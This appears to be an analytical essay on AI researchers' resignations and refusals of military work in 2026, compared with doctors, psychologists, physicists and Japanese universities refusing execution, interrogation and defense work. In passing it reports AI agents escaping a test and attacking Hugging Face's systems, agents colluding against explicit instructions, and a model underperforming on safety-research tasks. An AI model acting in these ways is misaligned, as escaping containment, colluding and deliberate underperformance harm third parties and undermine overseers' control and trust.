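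A union could also help staff avoid misjudging their colleagues' views, because it can poll members in secret and give managers the result without naming anyone. But some DeepMind staff presumably accept Hassabis's case, and a union that campaigns on defense contracts may struggle to recruit them.

### Why 2018 did not happen again

In 2018, Google gave up Project Maven within two months of the employees' letter. The 2026 letter failed overnight. It had about 600 signatures, compared with nearly 4,000 in 2018, but the earlier letter circulated for weeks and the later one came mostly from AI researchers. The number of signatures probably did not decide the outcome in either year.

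In 2018 Google had no published rule on weapons, and its leaders were willing to write one. They kept that rule for nearly seven years but had withdrawn it by 2026, so employees could not appeal to it or expect it to return. Layoffs and the loss of internal forums had also reduced employees' influence.

By 2026, refusing Pentagon work had become politically riskier. When Google left Maven, the worst it faced from Washington was criticism, such as General Dunford's. In 2026, executives saw the president threaten Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences". A manager who privately agreed with the 600 signatories now had to weigh a few resignations against the possible loss of every federal customer.

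Researchers had less power in the labor market than their salaries suggest. A few leading scientists can still choose among employers, but most of the large American companies that train frontier models had signed the same kind of agreement. A researcher who left Google over the Pentagon deal would face the same problem doing similar work at OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic was the exception, but even there she would be building a model for military customers. Leaving, which Hirschman calls exit, puts less pressure on an employer when every alternative has the same defect.

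Maven had its own team at Google, and anyone who objected could refuse to join it. By 2026 the Pentagon was buying access to general models that Google had built for its other customers. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading long documents improves it for both schools and intelligence analysts, and she has no separate military project to refuse. A right to abstain would protect the few people who adapt the model for classified networks, but not the thousands who help build it.

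Some DeepMind employees seem to have recognized this. In May they were considering what they called research strikes, in which they would stop improving services such as Gemini. A strike would put pressure on Google where it needs its researchers most, but it would also withhold improvements from civilian users. It would work only if many people joined, and each would have to refuse ordinary work that almost nobody considers shameful.

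## Whether to work at a frontier AI company

Unlike the DeepMind staff who considered research strikes over one customer, some researchers object to the ordinary work itself. They think that building ever more capable general models could end in catastrophe whoever buys them, and some conclude that people who care about safety should not work for the companies that build them. Few AI researchers would have taken that position seriously in 2015. By autumn 2026, Yoshua Bengio supported it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honors in computer science, for his work on deep learning.

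### How extinction risk became a respectable subject

For years, a researcher who warned in public that AI might wipe out humanity risked looking foolish. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared this fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Remarks like his were boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, because they classed the subject as science fiction and AI research as engineering. They also had some basis, since the systems of the time did narrow jobs such as labeling photographs, and nobody could experiment on a powerful machine that had escaped control.

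In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained, Bengio admits that he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time, until ChatGPT changed his mind. Fortune (2023) reported that he and more than 1,000 other experts signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI research. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

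Many researchers had probably worried more than the field's public manner suggested. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when the question specified humans losing control of AI. The second figure should not have been higher, since losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster. The answers are therefore better evidence that respondents took the danger seriously than of its size. If few of them said so at work, each could have thought the worry unusual, as may have happened with environmental harm among the students Abdalla and colleagues describe.

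Researchers still treat some ways of discussing extinction risk from AI as unacceptable, but they draw the line in a different place. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged people to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He contrasted sober analysts with the sensational voices of 2023 and 2024, whom he blamed for a backlash. A researcher can now discuss extinction without embarrassment if she sounds like an analyst. Some critics objected that Amodei was grouping people who had reasons for a high estimate of the risk with people who were merely sensational.

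### Capability research and safety research

People who took the risk seriously had long kept a clear conscience about working in AI by distinguishing capability research, which enables models to do more, from safety research. Safety research aims to make models do what people intend, which is usually called alignment, and to detect when they don't. On this view, a careful person could join a frontier company as long as she worked on safety.

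Training from human feedback shows why the distinction is hard to apply. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. People compare the answers and pick the better ones.
3. Developers train a second program to predict which answers people would prefer.
4. They adjust the model until its answers score well with that program.

Paul Christiano, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to teach a machine goals that nobody could write down as a formula. The method made language models better behaved and also much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Later that year the company used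 a similar method to build ChatGPT, whose success drew competitors into the race that safety researchers now deplore.

Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI safer, but it also became one of the most valuable capability advances of the decade. Defenders can argue that companies would have found another way to make models usable, perhaps with worse behavior, while critics can argue that the method removed the main obstacle to selling models. Both positions are guesses about what would have happened without it.

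Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic use this overlap as a defense, arguing that safety and capability do not inherently conflict because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. But the consequences can be worse when a powerful model does stray. If a new model strays half as often as the old one but does ten times the damage each time, the expected harm is five times as great.

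Tests of dangerous behavior are easier to defend as safety work, because a bad result can stop a release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model in autumn 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But engineers also learn from the same results what to fix before the next attempt. Companies also use AI for some of this research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse on work framed as safety research, and associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts.

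### Coxon and Robinson resign

Jacob Coxon worked on AI capabilities. He spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. In September 2026 he announced in a series of posts that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people and can improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first.

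Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He therefore objected to taking part in the race at all, however careful a company's procedures are. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but his warning was unlikely to raise its value.

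David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, explained in *The Atlantic* on October 3 why he had quit after three and a half years at the company. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework for handling dangerous capabilities. As late as September 10 he was advertising for someone to edit the company's safety disclosures, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), which gives a long account of his reasons for leaving.

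Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. The company "has thrived by trial and error", he wrote, releasing products and repairing faults as users found them. That method guarantees regular failures, which grow as the systems become more powerful. In summer 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company strengthened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. An alarm went off but did not shut the model down, and staff stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

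He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of preventing plane crashes or reactor meltdowns. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, and that it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage.

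The nuclear comparison is persuasive about procedures, but engineers understand how a reactor fails far better than anyone understands how a model does. Robinson partly allowed for this by asking for new science, to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before companies build much stronger ones. His remedy also requires careful people to take jobs at AI companies, but five days later Bengio asked such people to leave.

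### Bengio's argument for leaving

Bengio's letter is an appeal to conscience, but it contains an argument with six premises:

1. Nobody knows how to control the most capable systems, and the failures have begun. He cites agents that colluded against explicit instructions and did things that would be crimes if a person did them.
2. No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
3. Safety efforts inside the companies do not slow the race enough, and they sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.
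4. The usual reasons for racing fail. Each company says that China or a less moral competitor must not get there first, but no country or company is prepared to build such systems safely.
5. Governments are not on track to regulate enough in time, although the companies themselves ask for rules.
6. Researchers have somewhere better to go. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work.

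He concludes that anyone who truly puts safety first should leave the frontier companies. He adds that he is not judging those who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than the public.

Some of the people he wants to persuade support the first premise. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee models, wrote in September that nobody can yet align these systems reliably and that existing techniques can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

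Taken literally, the second premise would also rule out LawZero's work, because LawZero means to build capable AI and no honest engineer could put the risk of that at exactly zero. A weaker version is much harder to dismiss. It holds that a private company has no right to impose a serious risk of catastrophe on billions of people who never agreed to it. Coxon made a similar point when he wrote that such a gamble should not start from "a private company's Slack". If this is right, employees who help a company take that risk share some responsibility for it, even if they personally reduce it a little.

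Bengio's third premise is his weakest. Safety staff could fail to slow the race and still reduce the harm, much as seat belts save lives without slowing cars. To show that they should leave, Bengio needs the stronger claim that their work at these companies does no net good, for example because it fixes faults that would otherwise delay a release or reassures regulators who ought to be alarmed. The history of human feedback makes this claim plausible for some safety work, but it is much less plausible for a test that stops a launch.

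The last premise depends on whether people outside the frontier companies can make a difference. Critics of Bengio's technical plan argue that his alternative may arrive too late because frontier models advance so fast and cost so much to match. He is also recruiting for his own organization. His recruiting doesn't invalidate his argument, but a reader who accepts his first five premises might still choose to work at a university, a regulator or an independent testing group.

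### Why people stay

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Shortly after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He wrote this as a current employee, a month before Bengio's letter, and his statement is the clearest example of the position that Bengio was arguing against.

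Joe Benton, whom Hubinger managed until Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, disagrees with people who take such statements for marketing. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says that Hubinger means them and has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models.

Even if the risk of extinction is high, whether Hubinger should leave depends on how much his presence changes it. Suppose the chance of extinction is 12% if he quits and 11.99% if he stays. With eight billion people alive, staying would save 800,000 lives in expectation, which would justify almost any job. But nobody can measure a difference that small, and if his work helps Anthropic race faster, staying could increase the risk instead. Someone with an interesting job and valuable shares has an incentive to guess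 in favor of staying. Bengio's confession about his own career is a warning about this kind of reasoning.

Benton describes many of his friends on safety teams as trapped. If they stop, less conscientious people may take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Coxon saw the same mood and called it "almost resignation". In his account, colleagues accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their own part as safe as they could. He asked them whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which they can do as employees, but he did not ask them to quit.

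In November, Amodei (2026) made a more hopeful case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalls that in about 2016 he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". His answer was that AI's risk depends on how developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, what safeguards they add, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, so it is not a fixed probability. He argues that because many organizations can now build powerful AI, people should ask how to build it as well as whether to.

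The argument is sound but limited. It applies better to a chief executive than to his staff, because Amodei can delay a model, while an engineer on the pretraining team chooses neither the safeguards nor the release date. It also assumes that a careful company makes the others more careful, an effect Amodei has called a "race to the top". Amodei had already conceded in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must also slow down.

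Critics doubt that the companies can be trusted to do so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. Google's principles on weapons did not last either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei simply asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

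### Where leavers went and what changed

Researchers had left frontier companies over safety before. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they led the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike said when he left that the team had struggled to get computing time and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". According to Lawfare, OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as the two men left. The neglect had therefore begun before they left, but their departure removed the people best placed to demand the promised resources. Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who had left by that August, including John Schulman, a cofounder.

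| Person | Left | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Founded a new AI company, Safe Superintelligence |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Planned to study poetry |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | METR, an independent group that tests AI systems |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Left the industry |

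Leike and Schulman moved to a company that they considered more careful, as people who dislike military work might move to a firm without military customers. Their moves did not reduce the number of competitors, and they strengthened the company that Coxon later accused of racing. The three who left in 2026 left frontier companies altogether. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Sharma had complained of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Six well-known people are too few to establish a trend, and such a table omits the many engineers who quietly change employers.

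Coxon's resignation had the most visible effect. His post had more than 115 million views within days. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention to AI risk, which the companies' chief executives then added to by calling for a slowdown. Amodei published his September essay the weekend after the post, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably.

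Coxon deserves at most part of the credit for this. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers, had already signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Both companies had also paused some training to investigate what their agents had done. Amodei wrote that he had come to his view over several months. The companies were also still competing, as OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

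Nolan observes that this resignation was unusual because current employees publicly confirmed parts of what Coxon said. Exit and voice, which Hirschman treated as alternatives, worked together here. Leaving let Coxon speak freely, and confirmation from Hubinger and Marks was hard to dismiss because they still worked at the company. Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, sorting has been weaker here than one might expect from military work, perhaps because many of the most worried people believe they can help by staying.

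OpenAI gave mixed signals about safety. On September 9, Christiano joined the board of the foundation that oversees the company, with a seat on the committee that gives final approval on safety decisions. Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days before Robinson's essay appeared and accused them of leaking. Robinson concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

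In his November essay, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei also proposed laws that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to employees'. Benton had left Anthropic over a similar concern, arguing that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Under Amodei's proposal, an evaluator could report a lapse without first having to resign.

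## Work that doctors, psychologists, physicists and Japanese universities refused

It is too early to say how much the researchers who left AI companies in 2026 changed, but refusals in other fields have had more time to take effect. American doctors have had a rule against helping with executions since 1980. Thousands of physicists turned down missile-defense money in the 1980s, psychologists withdrew from interrogations at Guantánamo in 2015, and most Japanese universities avoided the defense ministry's research grants for most of a decade. Other people usually did the work they refused. The main exceptions are two American states where executions stopped after doctors were told, or decided, not to help.

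### Doctors and lethal injection

Lethal injection uses a technique from anesthesia. In the protocol an Oklahoma anesthesiologist devised in 1977, the prisoner gets an anesthetic, then a drug that paralyzes him, then potassium to stop his heart. The American Medical Association (AMA) ruled in 1980 that doctors must not take part, two years before any state used the method.

The American Medical Association's *Capital Punishment*, the current version of the rule, is much more exact than any pledge against autonomous weapons. It leaves a doctor free to hold her own opinion of the death penalty but lists the acts she may not perform. She may not choose an injection site, start an intravenous line, watch the heart monitor (even remotely) or give technical advice. She may certify the death once someone else has declared the prisoner dead, and she may give him a tranquilizer beforehand if he asks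 for one.

Only state medical boards can take away a doctor's license, and according to Truthout's *Practicing Medicine on Death Row*, the AMA prescribed no sanctions of its own. The surgeon Atul Gawande (2006), in *When Law and Ethics Collide*, found that 35 of the 38 death-penalty states explicitly allowed doctors to take part in executions, and 17 of those required it. States commonly promised these doctors anonymity and legal immunity. Several had faced challenges to their licenses, but none had lost one. In a 1999 survey, only 3% of doctors knew of any guidelines on the matter.

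The board that certifies anesthesiologists announced in 2010 that it could revoke the certification of those who helped with executions, and many hospitals won't employ anesthesiologists who aren't certified. When a panel of legal experts later recommended that medical staff supervise executions, several doctors at Harvard Medical School replied that other boards should revoke certification too.

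### The doctors who took part

Gawande located 15 medical professionals who had helped with executions. Four doctors and a nurse agreed to talk, and together they had helped with at least 45 executions. None was a zealot for the death penalty, and most said they had gradually found themselves in the role.

The doctor Gawande calls Dr. A agreed to watch a heart monitor during executions because the prison warden, who was his patient, asked him to. When technicians could not find a vein, he put in the intravenous line himself, swabbing the skin with antiseptic out of habit. The state later made him testify in public about the execution. Somebody pasted a sign reading "THE KILLER DOCTOR" on his clinic door, and he quit, although the medical board upheld his license and, by his account, 90% of his patients supported him. He told Gawande that he would never have become involved if he had known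 that the AMA opposed doctors' participation.

Two other doctors replaced ones who had quit. Dr. B began after two physicians, unnerved by hearing heartbeats after an electrocution, refused to come back. He pronounced deaths at about 30 executions but refused to advise on veins or doses, and the team found others who would. Carlo Musso, who opposes the death penalty, took over the work in Georgia when the previous doctors withdrew. He thought it wrong to abandon prisoners in their last moments, and compared a death sentence to a terminal illness that he was not allowed to cure. Gawande answers that the prisoner is not really a patient, because he can't refuse the doctor's care or even learn the doctor's name.

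States could also carry out executions without doctors by giving the work to people with less training. Kentucky and Illinois passed laws forbidding doctors to take part, and officials there planned to rely on nurses instead. In 2008 the Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's procedure, in which a phlebotomist (a technician who draws blood) and an emergency medical technician insert the needles.

### Where executions stopped

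In February 2006 a federal judge in the case of Michael Morales, a California prisoner, found evidence that six of the last eight people executed in the state were still breathing when they got the paralyzing drug, so they may have suffocated while conscious. He ordered the state to have an anesthesiologist present or to use the anesthetic alone. The professional associations protested at once, but prison officials found two willing anesthesiologists within two days.

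The two doctors withdrew when an appeals court added that they would have to give more drugs themselves if Morales woke or was in pain. The law professor Deborah Denno (2007) writes in *The Lethal Injection Quandary* that their refusal halted every execution in the state. California has not executed anyone since, partly because of later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium.

North Carolina executed 27 people between 2000 and 2006. In January 2007 its medical board warned that doctors who took part in executions might face discipline. State law required a doctor to be there, so executions stopped. The state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board could not punish doctors for doing what the law required, but by then prisoners were challenging their sentences on other grounds, and executions did not resume.

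Doctors' refusals had more effect in California and North Carolina than in the other states, where far more doctors refused. Officials in those two states could not hand the job to a technician, and the doctors they needed had either refused or been threatened with discipline. A legal requirement for a doctor was not enough to stop executions, since 17 states had one and most of them found doctors who would help.

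### Why botched executions can't be blamed on the ban

In *Gruesome Spectacles*, the political scientist Austin Sarat examined 8,776 American executions from 1890 to 2010. He counted an execution as botched when something broke down or the staff departed from the protocol for that method. Santa Clara University's *"Botched" Executions* reproduces his figures.

| Method | Executions | Botched | Rate |
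|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal injection | 1,054 | 75 | 7.12% |
| Lethal gas | 593 | 32 | 5.4% |
| Hanging | 2,721 | 85 | 3.12% |
| Electrocution | 4,374 | 84 | 1.92% |
| Firing squad | 34 | 0 | 0% |

Lethal injection, the execution method most like medicine, has the worst record of failures, and it is the one doctors' associations have told their members to avoid. Some evidence suggests that the ban causes the failures. At the first lethal injection, in Texas in 1982, the warden mixed all the drugs together and they clotted into white sludge. One of the two doctors watching reportedly said, "I could have told you that." They had agreed only to pronounce death and had refused to advise on the injection.

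But the AMA adopted its ban before the first lethal injection, so nobody can compare injections before and after it. The figures also don't separate executions that doctors helped with from those they didn't, and Denno argues that doctors take part more often than people suppose. Dr. A was there when technicians failed to find a vein in three prisoners who were obese, had injected drugs, or both. Such prisoners are hard to inject no matter who does it, a difficulty that doesn't arise in hanging.

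The ban, which was 42 years old by 2022, also can't explain sudden changes. States botched seven of 19 attempted executions that year (37%), according to Death Penalty News (2022), which blamed unreliable drug suppliers and poorly trained prison staff. Drug shortages, which got much worse after manufacturers refused to sell for executions, are a better explanation.

The rates of botched executions are disputed. Conklin (2022), in *Botched Statistics on Botched Executions*, calls them highly misleading "at best" and says the firing-squad figure leaves out blatant failures. Gawande describes a likely example from Utah in 1951, when all five riflemen shot a man on the wrong side of his chest and he bled to death slowly. Even if none of the 34 firing-squad executions had failed, that would be weak evidence that firing squads fail less often than injections, because there would be about an 8%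 chance of seeing no failures if the two methods failed equally often.

### Psychologists and interrogation

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US military used psychologists and psychiatrists to advise interrogators at Guantánamo Bay. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that psychologists could ethically do this, and that their presence helped keep interrogations safe and legal. The following year the American Psychiatric Association told its members not to take part. Within weeks the Pentagon said it would try to use only psychologists.

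The work relocated to a neighboring profession. In Abbott's terms, psychiatrists gave up a jurisdiction and psychologists acquired it. Many psychologists were appalled. In 2008 the association's members voted by about 59% to 41% to keep psychologists out of places that violated international law, but the vote changed little in practice.

The association hired an outside lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. In July 2015 he reported, in Sidley Austin's *Independent Review Report to APA* (2015), that the association's officials had colluded with the Defense Department between 2005 and 2008 and had then run a secret joint venture with it. According to Social Science Space (2015), he found that the officials wanted to "curry favor" with the department, and that their collusion may have enabled abusive interrogation. Aalbers and Teo, in *The American Psychological Association and the torture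 complex*, add that the officials wanted to protect and expand psychologists' role. Some military psychologists reject these findings. The association's military division set up a task force to respond, and several of the people Hoffman named later sued for defamation.

In August 2015 the American Psychological Association's council voted 156 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations (Rhodes, 2015, *APA votes 156-1 to end psychologists' participation in interrogation*). By the end of the year General John Kelly, whose command included Guantánamo, had withdrawn psychologists from a wide range of work with detainees. This is the clearest case in this section of a professional rule changing what a government did, and the change took about four months.

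The victory was limited, because the military needed far less from psychologists in 2015 than in 2005. President Obama had restricted interrogators to the methods in an army manual, and Guantánamo held only about a hundred prisoners, so interrogators could carry on without psychologists. The rule also allowed psychologists to work at Guantánamo only for the detainees themselves or for an independent human rights body. Detainees therefore lost one source of care, because military psychologists could no longer treat them. In 2018 the council voted down a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees again, because critics feared it would lead psychologists back into interrogation.

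The threat to licenses had had little effect. State boards dismissed or declined to pursue complaints against several psychologists who had worked on interrogations. Kelly acted because the association had changed its ethics code, and the armed forces did not want their psychologists to violate it.

### Physicists and missile defense

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. It was called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars by its critics. It depended on lasers, particle beams and software that did not exist, so the Pentagon wanted university scientists to work on it.

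In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They called the Strategic Defense Initiative ill-conceived and dangerous, arguing that it could not work and would speed up the arms race. By the following May, about 6,500 scientists and graduate students had signed, including 15 Nobel laureates and more than half the faculty of the 20 leading physics departments.

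A signatory who broke the pledge risked only embarrassment, and keeping it often required no sacrifice. A theorist who studied quarks, for example, was unlikely to want a missile defense grant. Most of the money went to arms contractors and government weapons laboratories rather than universities, and the office that paid for university research reported far more applicants than it could fund.

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas, an authority on software design, resigned from a panel that paid $1,000 a day and advised the Strategic Defense Initiative on battle-management software. He argued that nobody could trust such software because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war. The panel continued without him, and that December it concluded that the software was feasible if the Pentagon simplified the system's design.

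The Pentagon spent roughly $30 billion on SDI by 1993 and never built the shield. The physicists had been right about the technology. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society judged that researchers would need at least another decade to find out whether beam weapons could work. Congress repeatedly gave the program less than Reagan asked for, and scientists' public criticism probably contributed to that. Their refusal to take grants is less likely to have had an effect, because the program did not run short of people. It stalled on technical problems, and then the Soviet Union collapsed.

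The work continued under other names. The Clinton administration turned the SDI office into a missile-defense organization with more modest aims, and the army began placing interceptors in Alaska in 2004. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield, now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in space. Many of the pledge's signers have retired.

### Japanese universities

Japanese scientists have refused military work for longer than any of the other groups. In 1950 the Science Council, which represents the country's scientists, resolved never to take part in research for war, out of remorse for what scientists had done in the Second World War. It repeated the pledge in 1967. In 2015 the defense ministry began offering grants for basic research that might later be useful to it.

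The Science Council of Japan replied with its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), which affirmed both vows and complained that ministry officials, not outside experts, would supervise the projects. It did not forbid anyone to apply, but asked each university to set up its own review of whether such research was appropriate. Atsushi Sugita, who led the committee, said at a news conference that its members had concluded lifting the ban could be read as permission for purposes that might become uncontrollable (The Japan Times, 2017).

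The ministry's procurement agency publishes the number of applications each year, most recently in a guide to its 2026 call (防衛装備庁, 2026).

| Year | From universities | From companies and public institutes | Budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 51 | 0.3 |
| 2016 | 23 | 21 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 22 | 82 | 11.0 |
| 2019 | 9 | 92 | 10.1 |
| 2022 | 11 | 91 | 10.1 |
| 2024 | 44 | 159 | 10.4 |
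| 2025 | 123 | 217 | 11.4 |
| 2026 | 291 | 269 | 12.9 |

University applications fell most sharply in 2016, the year before the Science Council's statement. Companies and public institutes cut their applications just as sharply that year, so something other than the Council, which critics often credit with the fall, was discouraging all three groups. Perhaps it was the low success rate, since the ministry had funded only nine of the first 109 proposals.

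The council's influence is easier to see in 2017, when the budget rose eighteenfold and companies and public institutes returned in large numbers, but universities did not. In 2019 universities submitted nine of the 101 applications. The ministry still found plenty of researchers to fund, but the work had shifted from universities to companies and public institutes. Some of it may have stayed at universities, because the agency allows a project's partner institutions to remain unnamed, so a university could work on a company's grant without appearing in the figures.

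Japanese universities then largely stopped refusing. They won 30 of the 47 awards in 2026, and 11 institutions won for the first time, according to an editorial in the Shinano Mainichi Shimbun (信濃毎日新聞, 2026). One of the 11 was Shinshu University, which had barred applications until November 2025 because it feared military use. It now has three projects, including one on storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said that academia's attitude had "clearly changed", according to J-CAST News (J-CASTニュース, 2026).

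Financial pressure explains much of Japanese universities' turn to defence research. The government has cut its support for national universities since 2004, which the editorial compares to starving out a besieged castle. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities 'cautiously commit' to defence research* (2026) also cites financial pressure, along with shifting attitudes, which China's military growth and the war in Ukraine have probably influenced. The government has also turned the Science Council from a state body into a separate corporation, which the editorial says could allow more political interference.

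The ministry also addressed some of the council's objections. It promises not to restrict publication or classify results, and says its officials will not interfere in the research. By 2025 it was offering grants that companies could not apply for and that let researchers keep their patents. These accounted for 29 of that year's 49 awards.

The boycott may have won better terms, but the agency's own staff still monitor each project. The ministry also plans to commission university research on weapons themselves from 2027, according to Shimbun Akahata (しんぶん赤旗, 2026), the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which opposes the plan. AI is already first on the list of 23 topics in the 2026 call, and the control of several drones at once is fourth.

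### Four conditions, and how AI compares

| Work | License that can be lost | Substitutes with the needed skill | Buyer who can wait | Public visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | Yes, but states shield doctors | Nurses, technicians, willing doctors | Yes, the prisoner stays in prison | High, though the staff are anonymous |
| Interrogations | Yes, but boards did not act | Psychologists for psychiatrists, then interrogators alone | Yes by 2015, less so in 2002 | Very low until 2015 |
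| Missile defense | No | Contractors, weapons laboratories, other academics | Yes, for decades | High |
| Japanese defense grants | No | Companies and public institutes | Yes, for a decade | High for the lead institution, low for partners |
| Military AI | No | Many, but few for the most capable models | Yes, but rarely has to | High for papers, low for classified contracts |

A medical license alone gave doctors little power to stop executions. It mattered in North Carolina and California because the state could not lawfully proceed without a license holder and had trouble finding one. Elsewhere, even where the law required a doctor, officials protected the doctors who took part and replaced those who refused. AI researchers have no license to lose, and no government needs a certified AI researcher before it can use a targeting system.

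In every case, it mattered whether others could do the refused work, and AI has many potential substitutes. Google's contract for Project Maven ended in 2019, and Palantir had taken up the work by the end of that year. Frontier models are different because only a handful of companies can train them. Those companies, though not their individual employees, are therefore somewhat hard to replace, as the two anesthesiologists in California were. The companies have not used that advantage together, and the Pentagon now has eight suppliers.

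People who refuse military work tend to forget that the buyer can wait. Japan's defense ministry kept its call open until universities grew poorer and public opinion shifted, and missing a year of basic research did it no harm. Persuading each new generation to join a boycott is harder than renewing a budget line. Defense departments can wait just as long for AI research, but they are less able to wait for work on deployed systems, particularly in wartime. Engineers who maintain a model already in use therefore have more power over a government than professors who turn down its grants, and they do more damage if they leave abruptly.

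AI work varies most in how visible it is to outsiders. Witnesses and reporters attend executions, so the public hears when one goes wrong, and SDI's critics could argue from published budgets and physics. The psychologists' role in interrogations took ten years to come out, and their association's council then acted within a month. University AI research is visible in much the way the Japanese grants were, since papers often name their funders. Work with a model on a classified network is hidden more like the psychologists' role was, and a professional body that wanted to object would first have to learn what its members were doing there.

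AI could acquire a counterpart to the doctor whose participation is required at an execution. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, though without giving them a veto. If a law also required their signature before a company released a model, an evaluator could stop a release by refusing to sign, as the anesthesiologists stopped an execution by refusing to take part. Companies would then have a strong incentive to look for more willing evaluators. California's prison officials took two days to find doctors who agreed to participate.

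## Who takes jobs that others consider immoral

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that employers had to pay more for work that carried disgrace. He observed that a public executioner earned more, for the amount of work he did, than people in any common trade. He thought opera singers were also paid extra because polite society despised them, and he expected their pay to fall if opinion softened, because more people would apply.

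Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, turned this idea into a model and tested it with Swiss wage data, two laboratory experiments and a survey. They predicted that jobs widely seen as immoral pay more than similar jobs, and that people who take them mind such work less than people who don't.

### A model with five workers

In the model, a worker accepts a job if

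w − e − θm ≥ u

Here w is the wage, e is the cost of effort, and m is how immoral the job is generally considered. θ (theta) is the worker's own aversion to doing immoral work, and u is her outside option, the value of her best alternative. A worker with θ = 0 doesn't care whether she works for a dairy or a cigarette maker, but one with a high θ needs a lot more money to choose the cigarette maker.

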